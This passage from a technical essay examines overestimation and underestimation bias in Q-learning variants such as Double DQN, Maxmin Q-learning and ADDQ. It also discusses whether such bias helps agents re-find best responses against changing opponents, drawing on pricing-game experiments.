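DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind introduced for Atari games, replaces the table with a neural network. It trains the network on randomly drawn samples of stored experience. To stop the targets from shifting with every update, it computes them with a target network, a copy of the main network that stays frozen until the next copy replaces it. If θ stands for the weights of the main network and θ⁻ for those of the frozen copy, the DQN target is

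r + γ max_a Q(s′, a; θ⁻)

In 2015 van Hasselt and colleagues noticed that this design already contains two sets of estimates. Their Double DQN selects the action with the main network and values it with the copy:

r + γ Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a; θ)

The change needs no additional network. It was tested on 49 Atari games, with scores scaled so that random play counts as 0% and a human tester as 100%. Games began almost as usual in one test and from positions a human expert had reached in a second, harder one.

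| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starts, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | |
| Usual starts, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | |
| Human starts, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

Agents have since far exceeded these scores. The comparison is still useful because, apart from the tuned version, DQN and Double DQN differed only in the target. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its estimates rose sharply as its scores fell, and Double DQN avoided this.

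The benefit of Double DQN varied by game. In Road Runner the score rose from 233% to 617%, but in Centipede it fell from 63% to 21% and in Atlantis from 452% to 321%. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite a slight overestimate. Later work with teams of learning agents found that Double DQN did not stabilise their training.

The target network is an older version of the main network, so the two share many of their errors. Just after each copy they are identical, so Double DQN is then the same as DQN. For the tuned version, van Hasselt and colleagues copied the network every 30,000 frames instead of every 10,000, so that the two would be identical less often. They also reduced exploration and changed the final layer, so the tuned scores don't isolate the effect of lower bias.

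### Training two value functions

If the second set of estimates is partly copied from the first, part of the maximisation bias returns. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, their estimates have errors of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each error in the second set has a 50% chance of being copied from the first. The estimate of the highest action value is then 0.25 too high on average, compared with 0.5 for a single estimator and 0 for two independent ones.

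*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) measured how much this matters in practice. Its algorithm trains two value functions on different batches of experience, and each supplies the values for the other's targets. The two functions share a network and differ only in its output layer, to save computation and let both benefit from the same learned features.

An experiment compared Deep Double Q-learning with Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game. It measured overestimation as the values the networks predicted minus the discounted rewards the agents actually obtained. Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Deep Double Q-learning overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and performed better in 47. Its aggregate score, an average excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 31% higher.

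Separating the two value functions further reduced the overestimation further. With more separate layers it fell, and with two entirely separate networks it often turned into underestimation. Performance did not follow the same pattern:

| Version | Shared parts | Aggregate score compared with Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Double Q-learning | All but the output layer | +31% |
| Two separate sets of final layers | Image-processing layers | +32% |
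| Two separate networks | None | +23% |

In a smaller test on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each value function its own store of experience, so that no step trained both. This again reduced overestimation, but performance fell slightly with the shared network and a great deal with the two separate networks.

The algorithm updates its networks half as often as Double DQN, which alone might have slowed the build-up of errors. But when its update frequency was doubled, its overestimation stayed below Double DQN's, although its performance dropped. Halving Double DQN's update frequency did not improve its scores. These results support the view that correlated estimators preserve some of the bias. They don't show that the least biased agent plays best, because the changes that separate the estimators also leave each one with less data or fewer shared features to learn from.

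### How underestimation can trap an agent

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* that estimates slightly too low at each update can keep an agent near a poor policy for a long time. They assumed that every update adds a fresh random error that never fades, to represent the errors of a neural network. The convergence theorem doesn't apply to this case because it relies on the noise averaging out.

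The example has two states. In the first, the agent can earn 1.1 by staying or 1 by leaving for the second. In the second state, every action earns 1 and keeps the agent there. With γ = 0.99, staying in the first state forever is worth 1.1/0.01 = 110, while leaving is worth 100. Each estimate contains an error drawn uniformly between −1 and +1.

Suppose the agent currently values the first state at v. Staying then appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99v, and leaving 100. If v is near 100, these numbers are so close that the errors often make leaving look better. The double estimator then records the lower value of leaving, which keeps v low. Ren and colleagues found three fixed points, values of v that an update leaves unchanged on average:

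| Value of the first state | Apparent value of staying | How often staying looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 100.162 | 100.26 | 62.2% |
| 101.159 | 101.25 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 110 | 100% |

At the lowest fixed point, the next value is on average 0.622 × 100.26 + 0.378 × 100 = 100.162, the same as the current value. From slightly below the middle fixed point, the value tends to fall back to 100.162, and from slightly above it, the value tends to climb to 110.

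Several fixed points can arise because a higher value for staying both raises the estimate whenever the agent selects staying and makes the agent select it more often. Together, these effects can raise the next estimate by more than the original increase. Ren and colleagues proved that any method that can amplify a change in this way has several fixed points in at least one task. An ordinary maximum can't amplify a change, but they left open whether Q-learning might have several fixed points for another reason.

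In simulations of the example with normally distributed errors and a learning rate of 0.01, nearly a third of 1,000 runs had still not found the best policy after 200,000 updates. Runs escaped when a series of lucky errors pushed the value high enough, but this was slow.

Q-learning would not do better here, because with errors that never fade it has no fixed point at the correct answer, which Double Q-learning can at least reach. If the second state has two actions, the larger of two errors averages 1/3, which inflates the state's value from 100 to 133.3. Solving the same equations for Q-learning then gives a single fixed point, where the first state is worth about 133.5 and staying looks better only about 60% of the time.

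Raising the targets more selectively did help. Ren and colleagues set a lower limit on the targets and calculated that limit by planning in a simplified model of the task built from stored experience. In the two-state example, a limit of 100.5 on the value of the first state was enough to move the agent off the poor policy. A limit of 100 also seemed to work, although it is below the lowest fixed point. The limit cuts off low errors but keeps high ones, which produces a slight overestimate. So a small upward bias can move an agent off a poor policy, but this one acted only on the state where the agent was undervaluing its best option. The method outperformed Double DQN in most of the Atari games they tested, but the simplified model alone did not beat the deep Q-learning methods.

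### Adapting the correction to local uncertainty

No fixed mixture of Q-learning and Double Q-learning is correct in every case. With actions worth 0 and 1, averaging Q-learning's estimate of 1.25 and Double Q-learning's estimate of 0.75 gives the true value of 1. With two actions worth 0, the same equal mixture gives 0.25, while Double Q-learning alone gives the correct value of 0. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) varies the mixture from one action to another.

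In one illustrative task, the agent can go left, go right or stop, and the best correction for one side is wrong for the other. Left leads to a set of actions with slightly positive average rewards, and right leads to a larger or noisier set with slightly negative ones. Q-learning may overvalue right because of the noise, while Double Q-learning may undervalue left, causing the agent to stop.

ADDQ learns the whole distribution of possible returns for each action instead of only the average, and keeps two sets of these distributions. When it updates the first set, the average of its target is

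r + γ [ β Q₁(s′, a*) + (1 − β) Q₂(s′, a*) ]

The weight β is the share of ordinary Q-learning. The agent sets it by comparing the variance of the returns for the action it took with the average variance over all actions in that state. β is 0.75 if the ratio is below 0.75, 0.25 if it is above 1.25, and 0.5 in between. Actions with unusually noisy returns therefore get a stronger correction. When all actions are equally noisy, they all get the same weight. The reasoning is that uniform inflation doesn't change the agent's choice.

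Maximisation bias shrinks as the estimate of an action's average return becomes more accurate, but the variance of returns that ADDQ measures doesn't. In the left-or-right task, Döring and colleagues showed that the average measured variance equals the variance of the rewards, no matter how often the agent has tried the action. ADDQ may therefore keep correcting an action whose value estimate is already accurate.

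When other agents are also learning, ADDQ's rule could also discourage the actions that the agent most needs to retry. In a longer game built from rounds of the stag hunt, the return from hunting stag varies with the partner's choice, while the return from hunting hare varies much less. ADDQ would then give Q-learning less weight for stag than for hare, so stag would get the less optimistic target. Döring and colleagues tested ADDQ only with single agents.

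The tabular version provably converges to the true values in a fixed environment, provided that the weights depend only on past experience and become equal for the two sets. In a grid with a false goal and a region of noisy, low rewards, the method's estimates were much closer to the truth than those of either method it builds on. On ten Atari games, with ten training runs each, it scored higher overall than both and never failed completely on a game, whereas each of them sometimes did.

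ADDQ did less well in simulated robot control, where overestimation tends to be more severe. It again improved on both of the methods it combines, but it performed far worse than clipped double Q-learning, which uses the smaller of two value estimates in its target and so tends to underestimate values rather than overestimate them.

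## When overestimation helps or hurts a single learner

When an agent learns by acting, its actions determine which data it collects. If it overvalues an action, it takes that action more often and learns more about what follows. Overestimation can therefore speed up learning, even for a single agent, if the overvalued actions lead to something valuable.

### Lan and colleagues' experiment

Lan, Pan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) with a variant of Sutton and Barto's two-state task. Going right from state A still ends the episode with no reward, while going left leads to state B, which here has eight actions. Each action ends the episode with a reward equal to a fixed mean, the same for all eight, plus noise drawn uniformly between −1 and +1. The agent should go left in the version where the mean is slightly positive and right in the version where it is slightly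 negative.

The agents used a learning rate of 0.01, no discounting and random starting values around 0. They explored with probability 0.1, so an ideal agent would go left in 95% of episodes in the first version and 5% in the second. Lan and colleagues measured how far each agent's probability of going left was from this ideal, averaged over 5,000 runs.

When B was the better option, Q-learning found the best policy fastest, while Double Q-learning settled on a worse one. When B was the worse option, every method found the best policy, but Double Q-learning found it fastest. Maxmin Q-learning, which Lan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, fell between the two.

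The paper gives the mean rewards as +1 and −1 in the main text but as +0.1 and −0.1 in the caption to the results. Only the smaller numbers fit the results. With a mean of +1, no reward in B could be below 0, so even an agent that underestimated would soon learn that going left was better.

Double Q-learning probably fails here because its two tables depend on each other, as in Li and colleagues' task with up to 80 actions. Lan and colleagues attribute the failure to underestimation, but the eight actions are equally good, so two fully independent tables would have no bias.

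### Why the agent corrects one error faster than the other

The agent takes its preferred action in 95% of episodes. If it wrongly prefers left, it visits B in those episodes and quickly collects the rewards that lower its estimates. If it wrongly prefers right, it visits B in only 5% of episodes, so it gathers evidence against its mistake 19 times more slowly. This may be why every method succeeded when B was worse, but Double Q-learning failed when B was better.

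The difference in correction speed is a reason to err on the high side when mistakes do little harm, but the bias doesn't show where the rewards are. B has the same noise and the same number of actions in both versions, so taking the maximum overestimates B's value whether its mean reward is positive or negative. Overestimation helps only if the noisy part of the task also happens to be the valuable part.

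In larger tasks, an agent may take much longer to correct an overestimate. Döring and colleagues tested ADDQ in a grid with a region of noisy, low rewards. Q-learning overvalued the moves that led into this region and the moves that stayed inside it, so the agent spent much of its time there.

Too much pessimism discourages exploration. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses methods that subtract an uncertainty penalty from each value. Suppose a familiar action is worth 1 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a rarely tried action is worth 1.2 with an uncertainty of 0.5. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 0.9 and 0.7, so the agent keeps choosing the familiar action and rarely collects the data that would reduce the penalty on the better one.

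### Maxmin Q-learning as a dial on the bias

Since the best bias depends on the task, Lan and colleagues designed Maxmin Q-learning to make it adjustable. The agent keeps N tables. For each action in the next state, it takes the lowest of the N estimates, and then uses the largest of these minimums in its target:

r + γ max_a min_i Q_i(s′, a)

It also uses the minimums to choose its actions. After each step, it updates one randomly chosen table with a sample of stored experience.

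With N = 1, Maxmin Q-learning is ordinary Q-learning. With N = 2, it differs from Double Q-learning. In the earlier corridor example, one table has 0.90 for going right from the middle cell and 0.60 for going left, while the other has 0.70 and 0.75. The minimums are 0.70 for right and 0.60 for left, so with γ = 0.9 and no reward, the Maxmin target is 0.63 whichever table the agent updates. Double Q-learning would use a target of 0.63 when updating the first table and 0.54 when updating the second.

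To calculate the bias, Lan and colleagues made the same assumptions as Thrun and Schwartz, with m equally good actions and errors between −δ and +δ. The target is then too high on average by

γ δ (1 − 2t), where t = [1/(1 + 1/N)] × [2/(2 + 1/N)] × … × [m/(m + 1/N)]

With one Q-table, t is 1/(m + 1), which gives Thrun and Schwartz's result, γδ(m − 1)/(m + 1). As N grows, t approaches 1 and the bias approaches −γδ, because the lowest of many estimates is almost always near the bottom of the range. The table shows the bias as a multiple of γδ.

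| Number of tables | Bias with two actions | Bias with eight actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.78 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.40 |
| 3 | −0.29 | +0.13 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.44 |
| Limit | −1 | −1 |

Li and colleagues class Maxmin Q-learning among methods that always overestimate, which contradicts this formula. They also criticize its control of the bias as coarse, which is fair, because with eight actions the bias jumps from positive with three tables to negative with four. The right number of tables, N, also depends on the number of actions. An agent with three tables overestimates the value of a state with eight equally good actions and underestimates the value of a state with two, so no single N suits a task that contains both.

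Taking a minimum can also make the estimates less noisy, even though each table learns from only a share of the data. If the tables divide the data evenly, the variance of the minimum is 12N²/[(N + 1)²(N + 2)] times the variance of a single table trained on all of it. This ratio is above 1 for two to seven tables and below 1 for eight or more. But with eight tables, the bias is zero only in a state with about 160 actions, so in a task with few actions the designer can't both remove the bias and reduce the variance.

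Lan and colleagues proved that the tabular version of Maxmin Q-learning converges to the true values under conditions similar to those for Q-learning. They also tested the method on Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill and the average reward per step is −1. They added the same amount of noise to the reward at every step, so the noise contained no information about where to go. With little noise, Q-learning, Double Q-learning and Maxmin Q-learning performed about equally well. As the noise increased, Maxmin Q-learning remained much more stable than the others. When the noise had a standard deviation of 50, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps.

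A neural-network version of Maxmin matched or beat its competitors in seven small video games. In Pixelcopter and Asterix, agents with fewer tables learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than agents with more. Lan and colleagues suggest that Maxmin agents may have finished ahead because they explored more widely early on. If so, the agents with less upward bias explored more, contrary to the explanation for the two-state task.

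### How maximisation bias differs from an exploration bonus

An exploration bonus also raises values to make an agent try things, but its size depends on how little evidence the agent has. Xu, Bi and Chang (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry*, use a rule that Jin and colleagues developed for single agents. It adds the following bonus to the target:

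c √(H³ι / t)

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, t is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that step of the episode, ι is a logarithmic term and c is a constant. After 100 visits, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after the first. Each reward is between 0 and 1, and every Q-value starts at H, the largest total reward possible in an episode.

With high probability, the bonus is large enough to keep every estimate at or above the true value. The agent then chooses a wrong action only when it overestimates that action's value, and each further trial reduces the action's bonus. Jin and colleagues used this to bound the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than √(H⁴SAT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. A hundred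 times as many steps raises this bound only tenfold, so the average loss per step falls towards zero.

Maximisation bias can greatly inflate the estimated value of an action that leads to a noisy state, even if the agent has tried that action thousands of times. It does not inflate the estimate for a rarely tried action that ends the episode.

The bias can shrink with evidence too. Döring and colleagues studied an action that leads to k equally good options with normally distributed rewards of standard deviation σ. Once the agent has tried each option n times, with a learning rate of one over the number of visits, the value of the action is too high on average by at least

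γσ √(ln k) / √(π n ln 2)

This lower bound falls with √n, just as the bonus falls with √t. But the bound is also proportional to the noise, so an action that leads to noisier options has a larger boost after the same number of trials. Bootstrapping can also make the decline extremely slow, as in the roulette experiment, and a constant learning rate can stop it.

Even with the overestimation bias, a series of poor rewards can leave the best action undervalued in any one run, because the bias is an average over many runs. The bonus guards against this, and the regret guarantee depends on that protection.

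Lee and colleagues argue that overestimation can worsen exploration and slow learning when states differ in how many actions they offer, because an epsilon-greedy agent tends to choose actions with larger maximisation biases. Suppose one door leads to a room with ten equally good options and another leads to a room with two. With γ = 0.9 and errors between −1 and +1, Thrun and Schwartz's formula gives an average overestimate of 0.74 for the first door and 0.30 for the second. On average, the first door looks better unless the second is worth at least 0.44 more. The agent then neglects the second door because it leads to fewer options, even if it knows little about them. Lee and colleagues make this point as a remark and did not test it.

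### Experiments that vary the bias

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* varies the bias in soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for controlling simulated robots. In actor-critic methods, an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates their values. A setting τ determines how much weight the critic gives to targets above its current estimate relative to those below it. At 0.5, the critic weighs both equally and learns an average. As τ approaches 1, it learns a value closer to the maximum. The table gives average scores on ten movement tasks, each with a highest possible score of 1,000.

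| Setting of τ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (ordinary SAC) | 658 |
| 0.6 | 714 |
| 0.7 | 731 |
| 0.8 | 683 |
| 0.9 | 588 |
| 0.95 | 365 |
| Lowered steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 | 746 |

Overestimation increased with τ, as did the variety of the agents' actions early in training. This supports the idea that inflated values encourage exploration. The best schedule started with a high τ and removed the extra bias by the end. A schedule that kept τ high for longer scored only 695.

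But τ affects both the bias and how soon the critic's values can improve. An ordinary critic estimates the value of the actor's current policy, so its values can improve only after the policy does. A critic that learns something closer to the maximum can raise its values before the policy improves. In a small test without noise, where there was no maximisation bias, the version with a maximum still learned faster. Overestimation may therefore explain little of the higher scores at τ = 0.6 and 0.7. Giving good outcomes more weight is also a deliberate choice, much like optimistic updating.

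Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Bou-Ammar (2017), in *An Information-Theoretic Optimality Principle for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the opposite schedule. They argue that early overestimates spread to other values and that the agent then wastes experience unlearning them. Their target lies between the average and the maximum of the next state's Q-values, staying closer to the average while prediction errors are large and moving towards the maximum as they shrink. On Atari games, this method produced lower Q-values and higher scores than DQN and also outperformed Double DQN. Since opposite schedules each improved on standard methods, though in different algorithms and tasks, the two results don't establish whether or when an upward bias helps during training.

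Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, adjusted the bias on four simulated robots. They started from TDDR, a method with two actors and two critics. One of their variants, DASC, computes its target by mixing the smaller of the two critics' estimates for one actor's action with a single critic's more optimistic estimate for the other actor's action. They tuned the mixture for each robot. The table compares DASC with TD3, which has one actor and uses clipped double Q-learning, and with TD3's predecessor DDPG, which has only one critic. Each cell gives the average bias, then the score.

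| Robot | DDPG | TD3 | DASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | +428; 641 | −187; 3,811 | −139; 5,524 |
| HalfCheetah | +102; 9,958 | −238; 10,105 | −47; 12,137 |
| Hopper | +315; 1,712 | −23; 3,197 | −27; 3,665 |
| Walker2d | +391; 2,063 | −82; 4,360 | −73; 5,050 |

The best mixture differed between robots. For HalfCheetah it was the most optimistic one available. DASC's values there were still too low on average, though less so than TD3's. The result therefore supports reducing underestimation, although the paper presents it as evidence that overestimation can improve performance. DDPG, the only method in the table that overestimated, scored lowest on every robot, but it differs from TD3 in other ways too.

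Bias alone doesn't explain the scores either. On Ant, two other variants had nearly the same bias, −155 and −161, but scored 5,779 and 4,444. When computing a target, the better one combined the actions both actors proposed, while the other used only one actor's action at a time. Chen and colleagues conclude that controlling the bias is not enough in a task that needs a lot of exploration.

Other work with neural networks found that uncorrected overestimation was harmful. The method in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) learns a distribution of returns and discards the largest values when it computes a target. Without this step, its performance fell substantially. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes overestimation as harmless for exploration while an agent is collecting its own data, but notes that it can make the value network's parameters grow out of control and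 leave the network less able to learn. That would particularly handicap an agent that has to keep learning because its partners or opponents keep changing.

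## The argument that overestimation helps an agent track a best response

A single learner in a fixed environment has to find the best action only once, but an agent facing an opponent that keeps changing may have to find it again after every change. The new best action may be one the agent stopped choosing long ago. Overestimation may therefore have another use, which is to help the agent return to such actions.

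1. The agent has learned its best response and now rarely takes any other action.
2. The opponent changes its behaviour, and an action that the agent had abandoned becomes the best one.
3. The abandoned action still has the low value that the agent learned before the change, so the agent keeps avoiding it.
4. If that value had been inflated, the agent would take the action again sooner.
5. If the action turned out to be bad after all, its rewards would bring the value down. A value that is too low gets no such correction, because the agent avoids the action and doesn't see what it now pays.

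If this argument is right, Q-learning should track a changing opponent better than Double Q-learning, which removes the overestimation and may introduce underestimation.

No published work appears to state this argument in full for maximisation bias or to test it directly, although parts of it have separate support. Lan and colleagues come closest. They argue that overestimation can encourage exploration, but their argument and their two-state experiment both concern a single learner in an environment that doesn't change.

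### Agents do get stuck with outdated values

The first three steps of the argument are the best supported. *Dynamic neighbourhood optimisation for task allocation using multi-agent* (2021) describes how an agent that stops sampling actions it once judged poor keeps using an old policy as its environment changes more and more.

For example, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents to set prices as two competing firms in a simulated market. Each agent chose among 15 prices, and the state was the pair of prices from the previous round. After two million steps, they froze the agents and calculated each one's best response to its partner. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response. The agents could have raised their discounted profits by 17.5% on average, but they never tried the deviations that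 would have done so. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, the average gain available was still 10.4%.

As exploration fell to zero during training, the agents kept to a narrow range of prices. Their value estimates for other prices stayed at their starting levels or were based on only a few trials. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also finds that Q-learning firms settle on fixed prices once exploration ends.

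The agents in the first experiment used ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95, so their targets included a maximum, but that wasn't enough to lead them back to better prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did not train Double Q-learning agents, which might have done worse.

### An example with two actions

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while action B used to give 0 and now gives 2 because the opponent has changed. The agent values A at 1 and B at 0. Its learning rate is 0.1 and it explores with probability 0.1, so it tries B on 5% of steps. After n tries, B's value is 2(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which first exceeds 1 at the seventh try, after about 140 steps.

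Now suppose that overestimation adds a constant 0.7 to one or both values.

| Values inflated by 0.7 | Tries before B overtakes A | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 140 |
| B only | 2 | 40 |
| A only | 19 | 380 |
| Both | 7 | 140 |

Inflating B shortens the delay by 100 steps, but inflating A lengthens it by 240. The increase is larger because an estimate moves more slowly as it approaches its target, and when A is inflated, B has to pass 1.7 on its way to 2. If the inflation were equally likely to fall on A or B, the average delay would be 210 steps, which is longer than with no inflation.

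The size of the inflation also matters. If it added more than 1 to B's estimated value, the agent would have preferred B before the change, when B's reward was zero. If it added 1 or more to A's estimate, B's would never overtake it.

Taking a maximum can produce this inflation. Suppose A ends the episode, while B leads to a state with eight options that are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates of them have errors between −1 and +1. With γ = 0.9, Thrun and Schwartz's formula gives an average inflation of 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7 for B. If A and B swap roles, A is inflated instead, and if both lead to that state, both are inflated. The layout of the task determines which actions are inflated, regardless of which action the opponent has just made better.

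### Games with only one state

Without the extra state, the example is a repeated game. An agent can learn it with the shorter rule for such games, which has no maximum in its target and so no maximisation bias. When rewards are noisy, the highest value in the table still tends to be too high, but the agent never copies it into another estimate, so double Q-learning has nothing to correct. The full rule behaves the same way when the discount factor is 0, the limiting case of Wagenbach and Sabatelli's finding that overestimation falls as the discount factor falls. An experiment with such learners on a repeated game can therefore test the effect of deliberate optimism but not that of maximisation bias.

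An agent can also treat a repeated game as a task with a single state that always leads back to itself, and keep the discounted maximum in its target. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analyse such learners in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. They split each update into the action's reward minus its current value, which is specific to that action, and γ times the largest Q-value, which is the same for every action. Any inflation of the maximum is in this shared term, so once the values have settled, it raises all of them equally.

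With γ = 0.9, the agent's value estimates settle at 10 for A and 9 for B before the opponent changes. If maximisation bias adds 0.7 to every target, they settle at 17 and 16. Both estimates are then 7 too high, but B's is still 1 below A's. After the opponent changes, the agent has to try B seven times before B's estimate overtakes A's, the same number as without bias.

Before the values settle, the inflation can put the abandoned action, B, further behind A. The agent takes A 19 times as often as B, so A's value inflates sooner. Suppose A's value is 10 and B's is 9 when the extra 0.7 first appears in the targets. After 100 steps, A's value has risen by about 4.3 on average and B's by about 1.2, which leaves B about 4.1 behind. If the opponent changed then, B would need about 450 steps to overtake A instead of 140.

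The same lag makes an abandoned action look better when values are falling. Banchio and Mantegazza show this in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players each have $2 to keep or invest. The invested money grows by a fixed factor and the players share it equally. With a factor of 1.8, each ends up with $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does, but each does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does. When both players stop investing, their estimate of the value of keeping the money falls quickly because they update it often. Their estimate for investing stays close to what it was when both invested. Investing soon looks better again, and both players return to it.

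Here an outdated high value does make agents retry an abandoned action, but investing is never a best response for these players, who have no memory of earlier rounds. The high value also comes from infrequent updates, not from the bias of the maximum. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cycles disappear if the algorithm updates the values of all actions at the same speed.

### Why an abandoned action gains no new bias

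A tabular update changes only the value of the action just taken, so the value of an abandoned action stays the same between tries, however inflated the other values become. Van Hasselt and colleagues draw a related distinction between overestimation and deliberate optimism about uncertain actions. They write that overestimation occurs "only after updating", which makes the agent too optimistic about things it seems to know well, but the argument holds only if the agent is optimistic about an action it has neglected.

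The agent tends to abandon actions that unlucky rewards have made look too bad, so the errors that remain in the values of abandoned actions are more likely to be negative. An abandoned action might keep some inflation from when the agent still used it, but its value may be too low even when the average target is too high.

Experience replay partly avoids this problem. An agent that learns from stored experience can update B's value without taking B again, and the update target then uses the current maximum value in the next state. If that maximum has become inflated, B's value rises. Lan and colleagues' two-state experiment used a store of 100 steps, so replay may have contributed to the advantage they found for overestimation.

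But replay also makes the agent relearn old rewards. In the example with A and B, the last 100 steps contain about five tries of B. Just after the opponent changes, all five have the old reward of 0, and replacing them takes another 100 steps. Lan and colleagues stored 10,000 steps in their video-game experiments, so outdated rewards would last a hundred times as long.

Neural networks can also change the value of an action the agent hasn't taken, since updating one value shifts others. These shifts can go in either direction, so they don't reliably favour the action the agent should retry. A more direct remedy is to make up for the missing updates. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) describes Repeated Update Q-learning, which repeats the update for an action's value. In simulations, it adapted better to changing environments.

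### Whether a changing opponent inflates the right action

When an opponent changes, an agent's estimates become less accurate. Larger errors can increase the maximisation bias, but the errors caused by an opponent's change are not random.

If the change makes an abandoned action better, the agent underestimates that action. If the change makes the agent's current action worse, the agent overestimates it but soon finds out, because it is still taking that action.

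The stag hunt shows how different the two delays can be. Suppose the learner hunts stag and values stag at 4 and hare at 3. If its partner switches permanently to hare, the reward for stag falls to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner then needs four tries of stag, or about four rounds, to value hare above stag. The opposite switch, from hare to stag, took about 220 rounds in the earlier example. A change therefore creates overestimates of the action the agent should leave, but the argument needs overestimates of the action it should retry.

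An opponent that keeps varying its behaviour also adds noise to the learner's rewards, which looks more promising for the argument. The noise is greatest for actions whose payoffs depend on the opponent, and these are often the ones that become best when the opponent changes. In a game with several stages, taking a maximum would inflate the estimated value of moves that lead to these actions.

But the amount of noise depends on how unpredictable the opponent is, not on whether the action is now worth taking. In the stag hunt, the payoff from hunting stag has a standard deviation of 0.9 whether the partner hunts stag 10% or 90% of the time, but the average payoff is 1.3 in the first case and 3.7 in the second. If the partner always hunts stag, which is when the learner gains most by joining it, there is no noise.

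Overestimation could still help in some games, such as one where a safe action ends the episode and a cooperative action leads to many similar options with noisy payoffs. It would do harm if the safe action led to those options instead.

### How high starting values wear off

Unlike new maximisation bias, optimistic initial values apply to actions that the agent hasn't tried. But this optimism fades as the agent tries those actions and updates their values.

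Suppose the agent in the example starts with values of 5 for both A and B, while A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. If it always takes the action with the higher value, it keeps returning to B until B's value falls below 1, which happens on the sixteenth try, when it reaches 0.93. A's value approaches 1 from above, so the agent never takes B again. If the opponent then changes and B starts to give a reward of 2, the agent will never discover this unless it explores in some other way.

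With random exploration, the agent keeps trying B, but while B's reward is still 0, each try lowers its estimated value by 10%. If the opponent changes immediately, B's value is 0.93 and overtakes A's after one try. If the opponent changes after another 20 tries of B, or about 400 steps, B's value has fallen to 0.11 and again needs seven tries to overtake A's. The high starting value therefore helps only when the opponent changes early.

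*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) compared high starting values with random exploration in a pricing game. Two firms sold identical goods that cost 1 to produce, and buyers would pay up to 2. The firms had no memory of earlier prices, so in equilibrium each would charge the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. In 1,000 simulations, agents that explored at random almost always reached this price. Agents that explored only because of high starting values settled on much higher prices, although each could have earned more by undercutting the other. When agents combined both methods, prices moved closer to cost as random exploration increased.

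Calvano and colleagues also cite Sutton and Barto's warning against high starting values in changing environments, and point out that a repeated game is always such an environment when rivals learn or experiment.

With noisy rewards and a constant learning rate, maximisation bias has an advantage over high starting values because the agent keeps producing it after the first change. But the bias arises mainly for the actions the agent is already taking.

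### The cost of correcting optimism

The last step of the argument assumes that experience soon corrects overestimation. This is reasonable when an action's value depends directly on its reward, but less so for maximisation bias, because the inflated value comes from the options in a later state.

A textbook section, *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, explains why false optimism from high starting values can last a long time. A state looks bad only once all its actions look bad, and an action looks good as long as it leads to a state that looks good. Suppose action B leads to a state with eight options that are all worth 0 but that the agent values at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent must try an option seven times before its value falls below 0.5, so bringing all eight below 0.5 takes 56 visits. Only then can B's value begin to reflect the correction, and if the opponent has changed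 again by then, much of the effort is wasted.

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, found this problem in fixed environments too. When rewards or transitions are noisy, Q-learning performs poorly early on because much of its learning goes into undoing biased estimates. Their alternative, G-learning, reduced the bias and found the best policy faster by penalising policies that commit too firmly to one action at the start.

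Underestimation also causes problems. In Wagenbach and Sabatelli's blackjack experiment, Double Q-learning underestimated values and played too defensively, tending to keep its hand when it could have drawn another card. The argument is right that underestimation can make an agent miss a good action, but an agent that keeps exploring at random will still try that action sometimes. The error becomes permanent only if exploration stops, as it did in the pricing experiment by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

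### The closest published comparisons

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes two deep Q-networks that overestimated their rewards while learning to play a zero-sum game against each other. Two equally skilled players should expect a total reward of about 0, but both networks predicted about 0.5 in most situations. The paper treats this as a fault that Double Q-learning might fix, and doesn't examine whether overestimation helped either network respond to the other.

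A direct test of the argument would run Q-learning and Double Q-learning with the same exploration rule, change the opponent's policy at a known moment, and count the steps each agent took to find its new best response. *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* (Xie and Szolnoki, 2025) compared the two algorithms among many learners, but did not measure how long agents took to find a new best response.

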